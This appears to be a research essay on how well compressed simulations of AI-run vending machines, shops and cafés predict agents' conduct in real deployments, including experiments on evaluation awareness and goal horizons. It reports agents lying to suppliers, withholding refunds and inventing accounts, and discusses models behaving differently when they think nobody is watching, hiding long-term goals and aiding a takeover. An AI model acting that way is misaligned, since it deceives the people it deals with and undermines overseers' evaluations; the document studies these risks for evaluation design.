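If the agent is aware of the simulation in only a tenth of runs, the observed rate of misbehavior is still a useful estimate. If it is aware in half of them, it could be entirely honest when it thinks people are real, or it could misbehave twice as often as the simulation suggests. Researchers could narrow this range by looking only at runs without awareness, but they would have to identify those runs reliably, and a model may be aware without saying so. These estimates also hold only if an agent convinced by a simulation would act as it does in a real business.

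*How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends realistic surroundings, clear instructions and no hints that the researchers want misconduct. It also says the model shouldn't show evaluation awareness. Vending-Bench doesn't meet at least this last condition, because several models have recognised the simulation. Petersson says this leaves evaluators unsure whether they are seeing how an agent would treat a real customer or how it acts when it thinks nobody can suffer. According to Vending Times (2026), he has also said it is unclear whether the models in a later Arena series recognised that they were in an experiment.

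Researchers could compare several versions of the same run, telling the agent in one that the customers are simulated, telling it in another that they are real, and leaving the question open in a third. They could also vary whether the agent expects anyone to review its conduct. If refunds fell only when the agent thought the customers were simulated, the likely cause would be its belief that nobody could suffer. If they fell only when it expected no review, fear of detection would be more likely. The agent might not believe what the researchers told it, though, especially if suppliers still answered overnight and the newest web page was nine months old.

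## What a simulated year can show about how far ahead an agent's goals reach

An agent's goal horizon is the length of time between its actions and the outcomes they are meant to bring about. A shopkeeper saving for retirement has a longer goal horizon than one trying to pay this month's rent, though both may order the same stock on the same day.

A model could end a simulated year with $15,000 because it is skilled at planning over a long span, or because it wants to do well when the program takes the score. The balance therefore doesn't establish that the model has a goal horizon of at least a year, and neither explanation requires it to care about anything that happens after the run.

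### Planning, the final score and what comes after it

Long-range planning often means giving something up now for a larger gain much later. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench is fairly good evidence of such planning. Chen and colleagues report that its early spending reduced its cash from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, long before the spending paid off. They point out that money in Vending-Bench 2 builds up more steadily once an agent has found workable suppliers and products. An agent that reordered whatever sold last week might do quite well there without looking far ahead.

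A long log doesn't prove that an agent planned far ahead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes whose only effects outside the agent were a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a run may be long partly because of its mistakes.

Profit at the end of the year is some evidence that the agent cares about the final score, or at least follows an instruction to raise it. It shows very little about how heavily the agent discounts the future. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that if every run has the same number of steps, H, and the only reward comes at the last one, then:

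discounted value of a strategy = γ^H × chance of success

The discount multiplies every strategy's value by the same number, so it doesn't change which strategy is best. With γ at 0.99 and 2,000 steps, the final reward keeps about two billionths of its weight, yet the agent should act as it would with no discount. The theorem covers goals that an agent either meets or misses, but the same reasoning applies to a bank balance. It doesn't quite fit Vending-Bench 2, which fixes the number of days but not the number of decisions.

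Experiments that change a model's beliefs provide more direct evidence that it seeks a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) further trained versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run on invented documents. In some documents, graders rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in others the reverse was true. The late version seemed to break promises to be honest more often when it believed that graders rewarded finishing the task. This is tentative evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it believes earns reward.

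An agent may separately care about what happens after the episode ends, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls having a beyond-episode goal in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines the episode as the span of time over which an action's consequences can directly affect how training changes the model. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, that span can't exceed six months, and it may be much shorter. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could still come to want gold coins over all time, because both goals might earn the same reward in training.

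What a developer calls an episode may not match this definition. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give the points, the episode in his sense is longer than a day, even if the developer treats each day as an episode.

A simulated year usually fits inside one episode. Whether training rewards the year-end balance or a benchmark's instructions name it as the target, a high balance on 31 December is no evidence that the agent cares about what happens after that date.

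Compression complicates this because Carlsmith measures episodes in calendar time, so a simulated year that takes ten hours to run is a ten-hour episode. He notes that a model might instead learn to think in units natural to its environment, such as simulated time steps or keystrokes, and that it is uncertain how these would translate into calendar time. A model trained to maximise its balance on day 365 could later run a real shop with a goal horizon of ten hours, a few thousand decisions or a full year, which is 876 times as long as its training episode. Carlsmith thinks this kind of uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely.

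The difference matters for safety. If no AI system could seize control from people until at least six months from now, an agent that cares only about reward within a shorter episode would have no reason to help prepare a takeover, and might expose another system's plans for one if that earned it reward. An agent trained on simulated years might have a reason to help if it had learned to plan by calendar date.

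### Three agents with the same balance

Three agents could run the same simulated vending machine with different goals. The first considers only what will happen within its next 500 decisions. The second considers only the next 90 calendar days. The third aims for the highest possible balance when the program records the score, whenever that is.

The standard run lasts 365 simulated days, with five decisions a day, and the program records the score on the last day. Stock usually sells within two weeks, or 70 decisions, so all three agents order it. Near the end they all stop ordering, because the shop is about to close and leftover cans will bring in nothing, and they finish with the same balance.

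Now suppose that on day 285 a supplier offers to take a $200 deposit and repay $300 on the day the shop closes. The repayment is 80 days and 400 decisions away, and it arrives in time to count towards the score. All three agents accept, so repeating this run a thousand times would not reveal any difference between them.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could make the same offer on day 285 while varying the number of decisions per day, the length of the run and the announced scoring date. In some versions, the shop would stay open after the scoring date, and the researchers would tell the agent this at the start.

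| Version | Decisions per day | Shop closes | Announced score | 500-decision agent | 90-day agent | End-of-episode agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | Day 365 | Day 365 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| More decisions | 20 | Day 365 | Day 365 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Longer run | 5 | Day 485 | Day 485 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Earlier score | 5 | Day 365 | Day 325 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

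At 20 decisions a day, the repayment is 80 days and 1,600 decisions away. In the longer simulation, it is 200 days and 1,000 decisions away. When the score is taken earlier, the repayment comes 40 days too late to count.

Two settings for each of the three factors give eight versions. The most informative one combines the longer run with the earlier score, so the program takes the score on day 325 and the supplier repays the deposit on day 485. All three agents would refuse. An agent that accepted would give up money that counts toward the score for money that doesn't, more than 90 days and 500 decisions later. That would be fairly strong evidence of a goal that reaches past the score. Accepting in the "earlier score" version is weaker evidence, because a 90-day window can happen to extend past the scoring date.

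A real model would be harder to interpret. It might accept out of habit, since a 50% return is a good deal in most of the business writing it learned from. It might refuse because it is short of cash, so researchers should also offer a deposit that pays back within a week. It might also refuse because it suspects a simulation and doubts that the shop will exist after the score. The faster pace would have to begin well before day 285, because the agent can learn its pace only from its own history.

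A more serious difficulty is that an agent may conceal its goals. Carlsmith argues that an agent that wants only reward within the episode will reveal this if offered reward for doing so. But an agent with long-term goals may prefer to hide them if it expects to have more power later, and a $100 profit gives it little reason to reveal them. Refusing the deposit therefore doesn't rule out a long goal horizon.

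No published study appears to have run the full design. The 50-day version of CEO-Bench comes closest, but Chen and colleagues shortened the run and moved the announced end at the same time, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes. They also compared agent programs that differed in the number of turns per simulated day, but the instructions differed too.

### Running down the shop before the end

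Since leftover stock adds nothing to the score in Vending-Bench 2, an agent has good reason to use up its stock as the year ends. Suppose 15 days remain, the machine sells ten cans a day and the storeroom holds 60. The agent can sell 150 more cans, so it should order at most 90. If it placed its usual order of 200 at $1 each, it would waste $110. It should also collect the cash in the machine before the last day, because Andon Labs requires the agent to do this manually.

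Fable 5 made a more elaborate plan of this kind in CEO-Bench. On day 469, it wrote a program that projected its cash to the end of the run, with weekly spending on operations falling from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. It also planned to use a cheaper AI model in its product for one week, when only 325 customers' bills were due, and to switch back the next week, when 2,300 were due. With so few bills due, a dip in quality would probably lose few customers, and any harm after the run ended on day 500 would not count. The plan is good evidence that Fable 5 looked several weeks ahead, but it is not evidence about the model's goals beyond the end of the run.

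The end date can also determine whether a run looks like a success. In *Factory-simulator* (2026), a team of agents using GPT-6.1 Terra ran a simulated factory for 52 periods. One run ended with a profit, negative cash and about 212,000 in unpaid customer invoices. It would look successful if scored on profit but not on cash, although customers might have paid much of what they owed within a few more periods.

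Knowing when an interaction will end can change how an agent treats others. Economists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the standard proof for a similar game, in which players give up some of their own payoff to help one another. In the last round, helping lowers a player's payoff and can't bring any future benefit, so a purely self-interested player won't help. Since everyone expects this, helping in the round before can't bring any future benefit either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

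Models differ greatly in how closely they follow this logic. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games that included ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth, then dropped to 0% in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), smaller models did not reason backwards from the last round, though the most capable of them responded to the type of ending.

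Hiding when a game will end seems to remove the last-round drop in cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know a game would last 15 rounds had average cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through the last round. The two studies used different models and rules, so this comparison is only suggestive.

In a simulation that ends after a year, an agent that treats its suppliers well until December may be protecting a reputation it will soon stop needing. If it cheats them in the last week, it might not have done so in a business with no closing date. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared a fixed end with a random one, keeping the expected number of rounds the same. A vending simulation could do this by giving each day a 1 in 365 chance of being the last. The expected time remaining would always be about a year, so the agent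 would have no known final week to exploit.

### Training on short and long tasks

Evidence is mixed on whether training on short episodes produces agents that can act only over short spans. If it does, developers could limit how far ahead an agent plans by keeping its training episodes short.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built sets of tasks with the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of steps. Longer tasks made training unstable because the agent had more chances to go wrong and it was harder to tell which actions had led to success. Bundling several steps into one action or dividing the task into subgoals made training more stable on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training.

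*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much less transfer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly, but it then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Small errors multiplied. On the eight-step tasks, the model chose the right action 68.8% of the time after the fourth step, even when researchers gave it a correct history. If it made no mistakes in the first four steps, its chance of finishing would be:

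0.688^4 ≈ 22%

This is close to the observed 25%. The model was very small, so the result may say little about current leading models.

Developers can also lengthen the tasks gradually. *h1* (2025) chained short problems into longer ones and showed, in a simplified mathematical model, that lengthening the chains gradually greatly reduces the number of attempts needed for training. If training uses only the longest tasks, that number grows exponentially with their length, because almost no early attempt earns any reward.

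These studies measure whether an agent can complete a longer task, not whether its goals extend to later outcomes. An agent that learned to solve long puzzles from short ones may have no goal beyond solving the puzzle. Training on longer examples can also make an agent persist in a way that looks like pursuing a distant goal. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on longer examples recovered better from setbacks but sometimes kept working on a solution that was already good enough, and broke it. On one text-editing task, the agent trained on the longest examples averaged 23 rounds per attempt and succeeded in three of eight attempts. An agent trained on examples half as long averaged 13 rounds and succeeded in five.

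### Choosing between sooner and later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also asked models directly whether they prefer a small reward soon or a larger one later, using a standard questionnaire designed for people. The human comparison group discounted rewards at a rate that halves their value after about 77 days. The models' rates were three to eight times lower, so a reward would take roughly 230 to 615 days to lose half its value. However, these preferences were unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

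The same researchers ran a test that resembles the deposit offer. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

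The strongest models can therefore identify a payment after the deadline as useless for a stated purpose. This makes the deposit experiment practical, but it doesn't show what the models' goals would be without a deadline. A single question about ten years also involves no waiting, even in simulated time.

Prompts can shift these choices considerably. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's answers changed between prompts that emphasised the future and those that emphasised the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future.

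*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* reports a similar effect in an experiment with repeated decisions. It adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat a treat at once or wait for a bigger reward. Agents decided each minute, over 19 simulated minutes, whether to keep waiting. Across 19,200 runs, about 76% waited until the end, and about half of those that gave in did so at the start. The odds of giving in at any minute were 66 times higher for agents playing a child than for those playing an adult. When the researchers removed both the age and the description of how much the agent wanted the treat, nearly all the agents waited. Much of the impatience therefore came from the assigned role. A simulated year could likewise give a different impression of how far ahead a model's goals reach if the instructions described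 a cautious family business instead of an agent that must maximise its balance by a fixed date.

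## Checking compressed runs against real deployments

The vending business comes closest to a matched pair of compressed and real-time runs, because Andon Labs has set it up both in a simulator and in real offices. At 300 to 600 times real speed, a simulated month takes roughly one to two and a half hours. In the offices, the agent runs in real time, and real people talk to it during the month.

### One business in a simulator and in an office

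In Project Vend, which began in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the nickname Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic gave the agent web search, a way to keep notes, control over prices and a Slack channel where staff could ask for products. Part of the business was still simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

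The agent lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave discount codes to staff who asked. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced it would end the codes, but it offered them again within days.

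One episode resembled the breakdowns in the early Vending-Bench runs. On 31 March, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had tried to report its daily fee to the FBI. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting that explained the confusion. In both cases a false belief led to increasingly strange actions, so this kind of failure had already appeared in simulation before the real deployment.

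Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and compare prices in a browser. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most effective changes. A supervising agent called Seymour Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Even so, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

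The improvement can't be credited to better models alone, because the tools and instructions also changed, and the customers, Anthropic's own staff, had begun to tire of pressing for deals. When Wall Street Journal reporters dealt with the agent, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. No agent had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from the company. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, it agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

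The agents in real offices gave too much away, which is almost the opposite of the misconduct in Vending-Bench, where recent models bargain hard, lie to suppliers and sometimes withhold refunds. The office agents ran on older models, which may explain part of the difference. But the simulated customers probably matter too, since the first Vending-Bench represents them with a demand formula, so agents never get requests for discounts from them. A model that gives in to anyone who asks could therefore have scored well there and lost money in an office.

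### A shop, a café and four radio stations

Andon Labs moved to larger businesses in 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April. Luna hired staff, though Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

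Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months after the opening, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Its balance had fallen by $40,000 to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the fall, leaving only $2,500 for wages, stock and model fees, so the balance may not include every cost.

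The café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its agent, Mona, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro until Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still not profitable by November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the model's fees matched or exceeded the revenue.

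Andon Labs also gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that all four started with the same instructions and $20, chose their own music and had to find sponsors. One sold an advertising slot for $250, but Petersson says the agents spent money as soon as they received it, often on new songs, and never made a clever long-term investment. Claude Fable 5 planned its spending weeks ahead in CEO-Bench, so skill at investing in a simulated company may not carry over to a real one. The comparison is loose, though, because the stations had tiny budgets and probably used different models for much of the six months.

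The vending machines have lasted longest. In spring 2026, Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that the one at Anthropic's headquarters was still running and that OpenAI and xAI had machines in their offices too. Petersson says the team opened a café because it had come to find vending machines too easy.

### What real time brought in

Real customers look for an agent's weaknesses. Andon Labs reports that people usually try to fool or manipulate each of its vending agents several times a day. When Anthropic staff voted on a name for the supervising agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that the colleague was the company's new CEO. In the café, Gemini agreed to a 99% discount. GPT was much harder to trick, but it also refused to give anything free to an influencer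 who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers. Petersson thought the offer might have been worth taking, but nobody knows whether it was.

A language model could play customers like these in a simulator, but choosing how many to include is harder. Staff at an AI company are unusually good at tricking an agent and unusually interested in trying, so several attempts a day may be far too many for an ordinary shop. The mix affects the result, because an agent would look safer than it is if tested only on polite customers and less safe than it is if tested only on Anthropic's staff.

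Human staff also complicate real deployments. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna decided to dismiss an employee in August, partly for lateness. Pirate Wires describes human involvement before the decision. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Sensible staff can make an AI manager look more competent than it is by quietly ignoring its instructions, whereas the helper agent in Vending-Bench has no such judgment to contribute.

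Spoilage is easier to simulate than the limits of a particular kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff said they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. A simulation can model spoilage with an expiry date, as CoffeeBench does. To reproduce the egg mistake, a designer would have to think of the missing stove before the agent ordered the eggs.

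Publicity brought in people who were more interested in the experiment than the coffee, and Euronews (2026) reports that many customers visited to see how AI might change everyday jobs. The café's early sales averaged roughly $300 a day if they cover about three weeks. Ten sales at an assumed $10 each would bring in $100, so a typical November day probably earned much less than a day in the opening period.

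Real records are also incomplete. When Andon Labs asked the café's GPT agent to justify its opening hours, it concluded from past sales that they were the best possible because the café had sold nothing outside them, though it had never opened at any other time. The agent may have chosen good hours by luck, but the only way to find out would be to try others. The same problem arises when a simulated machine sells out, but there the researchers can look up the true demand and see how much the mistake cost.

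Idle hours also affected how the agents behaved. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". According to one message, their efforts had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. Andon Labs observed that many models used increasingly exaggerated language as they talked to themselves and to each other. If these agents had skipped to the next morning, as agents in Vending-Bench can, they would not have had the idle hours in which they drifted.

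Waiting caused a similar problem during the day. Customers at one machine wanted refunds, which Andon Labs handles by hand, and the team didn't respond for some time. After about half an hour, the supervising agent was writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and creating many useless notes and tasks. If a simulator had skipped straight to the team's reply, the same half-hour would have passed in simulated time, but the agent wouldn't have behaved this way. This is good evidence that the number of decisions an agent makes during a delay can matter more than the delay itself, although it comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model.

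Some delays in real deployments never end. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, the store's agent mentions vendors who ignored it, broken tools and conflicting cost figures. The agent also writes that Andon Labs could have given it a simulation but chose a real lease and real employees. That makes the shop useful for studying how an agent treats people it believes are real.

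### One history and no second try

The café's change of model shows why Petersson's "N equals one" problem is hard to solve. The observed change combined several effects:

change in profit = effect of the new model + fading publicity + season + everything else that changed

One café provides only the total. Petersson's chart, on which GPT seemed to do better, leaves out fixed costs. GPT also took over a café that already had permits, suppliers and trained staff.

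Alternating the models every two weeks would spread the effects of publicity and season more evenly between them. But the models would share one set of suppliers, customers and debts, so each one's results would depend partly on what the other had done. If Gemini gave away free coffee in one fortnight, GPT would have customers who expected it in the next. Andon Labs could avoid this by using vending machines, which are cheap enough to install in several offices at once, and assigning models to them at random. Seven machines would still be a small sample, though, and each office has different people.

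Human help also makes real results harder to interpret. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents about profit helped keep them on track, and its reviewers stopped an agent from emailing MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms for a vending machine business. A company would want such protections in a real deployment, but a researcher who compares the result with an unsupervised simulation is also measuring the effect of the help.

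### How to fork a real deployment

A forked deployment is an attempt to combine a real history with the ability to repeat a test. Petersson describes the method in outline, and it works like this:

1. Researchers choose a moment in a real deployment, such as the arrival of a customer's request.
2. They copy the agent's history up to that moment, along with the environment it works in.
3. They start the copied agent and let a simulator supply everything that happens next, while the real business carries on separately.
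4. They return to the same moment and repeat the test, using either the same model or a different one.

Andon Labs used this method to study an incident at the radio station run by Gemini. A listener had asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches in the Second World War, and Gemini had played it. The team sent the same request to copies of the station, running 25 trials per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. In some trials, Gemini's reasoning included the song's history and the need for care before it played the song anyway.

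Twenty-five trials are enough to separate Grok from Claude but not to rule out rare failures. If a model played the song 11% of the time, the chance of 25 refusals in a row would be:

0.89^25 ≈ 5%

The results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely rule out a failure rate of around one in ten. Gemini's result, near one half, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

All the forked trials also started from the same history. They can show how often a model plays this song after these particular months on air, but the rate might be different at a station with other listeners, or one where an earlier complaint had made the agent more careful. When a new model replaces Gemini, it reads a record of Gemini's choices. In the trading experiment, some models continued an earlier model's drift when they inherited its history, so the Grok result may partly reflect Gemini's example.

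Petersson says forking dramatically reduces simulation awareness, and that during the first few turns a model can't know it is in a simulation. Andon Labs gave no rates of simulation awareness in the talk. In a live demonstration, Petersson copied the San Francisco shop and asked its agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. The agent answered that it was running "a very real store", and it also refused to run a command that would have deleted the files on its computer. The answer about the store is encouraging, but an agent can suspect a simulation without saying so.

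### How quickly a fork loses its realism

At the moment of the fork, everything the agent can read comes from the real business. Every later message comes at least partly from a simulator. There seems to be no published measurement of how fast this matters, but a simple example gives a sense of scale. Business Today reports that the café's agent wakes in cycles of roughly 30 minutes, or 48 a day if it also wakes at night. Suppose its context window holds the last 200 cycles. After a fork, the simulated share of what it can see would be:

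simulated share = cycles since the fork / 200

Half of the forked agent's visible history would be simulated after about two days, and all of it after just over four. Its notes would still contain facts from the real café, but the agent would keep rewriting the notes in response to simulated events. A fork that ran for a year would therefore be an ordinary simulation for nearly all of that time, though it would have had an unusually good starting point.

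Realism may also fail earlier than this, because one impossible reply can reveal the simulation. Weather and public holidays are safer to simulate because they don't depend on what the agent does, so the simulator can copy them from real records if the fork starts at a past date. But customers and suppliers respond to the agent. If the copied agent raises the price of coffee on its first day, the simulator can no longer use the café's real sales for the rest of that week to decide how many cups to sell.

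Running a fork quickly also makes its calendar run ahead of the real web. Running the fork at real speed would avoid this but give up the time saved by compression.

Researchers could measure the loss directly by starting a fork at a past date, such as 1 June, letting the same model continue, and comparing the result with the log they already have of what really happened next. A judge could read one extract from the fork and one from the real log and guess which is which, as in the coding tests described earlier. Repeating this for extracts from the first hour, the first day and the first month would show when the judge starts to succeed. Researchers should also compare spending, discounts and refunds, because an extract can read convincingly even when the simulated customers are far too generous.

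### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI uses a related method on a much larger scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, which estimates before release how a new model will behave with the public. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. It forecasts the rate of each kind of unwanted behaviour from the number of replacements that contain it, and after the release it can compare the forecast with the rate in real use.

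The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. OpenAI recorded its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking before the model's release. Among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. A baseline of deliberately difficult prompts was only slightly better than chance, at 54%.

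Forecasts of the exact rate were less precise. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around a factor of ten. OpenAI also simulated a model it had already released, for which the right answer was known, and traced much of the error to imperfect simulation of the surroundings. Changes in what users asked for contributed less. Forks of a shop or café could be checked the same way.

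GPT-5.2 also labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), while it labelled traditional tests correctly almost every time. This supports Petersson's claim about the first turns of a fork, because a replayed conversation is in effect a one-reply fork.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay because their surroundings change and a mistaken command could do real damage. OpenAI tested replay on 120,000 records of its own staff using coding agents, with another language model simulating the tools. When the simulator had no extra help, a judge picked its version as the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. Giving it the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to other sources raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Access to thousands of real supplier emails might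 improve a vending simulator in the same way.

These results are the best evidence so far that a simulation built from real records can predict real conduct. They don't extend to a simulated year, because OpenAI replaces only one reply. The older model wrote everything before it, and nothing happens afterwards. A new model could make a small mistake in each of 200 decisions without any of them affecting the next, so debts, habits and misleading notes can't build up. OpenAI tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates, but it was forecasting behaviours that appear in ordinary conversations, and most of those behaviours don't need months to develop.

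The method can also miss rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If customers ask a more capable model for different things, old conversations will be a poor guide to new ones. This problem would be worse for an AI-run shop, because its own prices and promises help determine who comes in.

### Running one task at several speeds

Researchers could test the effect of compression itself by running one task at several compression ratios. Suppose they install a real vending machine for 30 days and build a simulator with the same products, starting money, model and instructions. They would first keep the number of decisions per day fixed while changing the speed, and then keep the speed fixed while changing the number of decisions:

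| Run | Compression ratio | Decisions per day | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | 360 | 16 | 2 hours |
| Slow simulation | 24 | 16 | 30 hours |
| Real-speed simulation | 1 | 16 | 30 days |
| Slow simulation with more decisions | 24 | 64 | 30 hours |
| Real machine | 1 | 16 | 30 days |

The fast simulation leaves the model an average of 15 seconds per decision, so a slower model would need a lower ratio. The program would slow a simulation down by waiting before giving the agent its next message. The text would stay the same, so the three simulations with 16 decisions per day should produce similar results. If they didn't, one of the clues described earlier would probably be revealing the speed.

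Comparing the two slow simulations would show how extra decisions affect the agent's behaviour. The busier agent would make 1,920 decisions in the month instead of 480, giving it more chances to correct a mistake and more of its own text to copy. If it gave more discounts or wrote stranger notes, researchers would know that they can miss such behaviour when a simulated month includes few decisions, whatever its speed.

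Comparing the real machine with the real-speed simulation would show how closely the simulated people and events resemble real ones. Keeping the real agent to 16 decisions a day would take some effort, because customers write whenever they like. The program could hold their messages and wake the agent every 90 minutes to make one decision. Some real customers would give up waiting, so the simulated customers would need to face the same delay and give up at a plausible rate.

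The real machine would still provide only one history. Researchers could deal with this by running the fast simulation 39 times, which would take 78 hours of computing if they ran the copies one after another. If the real result came from the same distribution as the simulated ones, it would have only this chance of falling outside their range:

2 / (39 + 1) = 5%

A real profit below all 39 simulated profits would therefore be fairly good evidence that the simulator is too easy. A profit inside the range would be weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a wide range could include the real profit even if the simulator were inaccurate. The researchers should make the same comparison for discounts, refunds and false statements to suppliers, because an agent in the office could earn the expected profit by overcharging some customers and giving free snacks to others.
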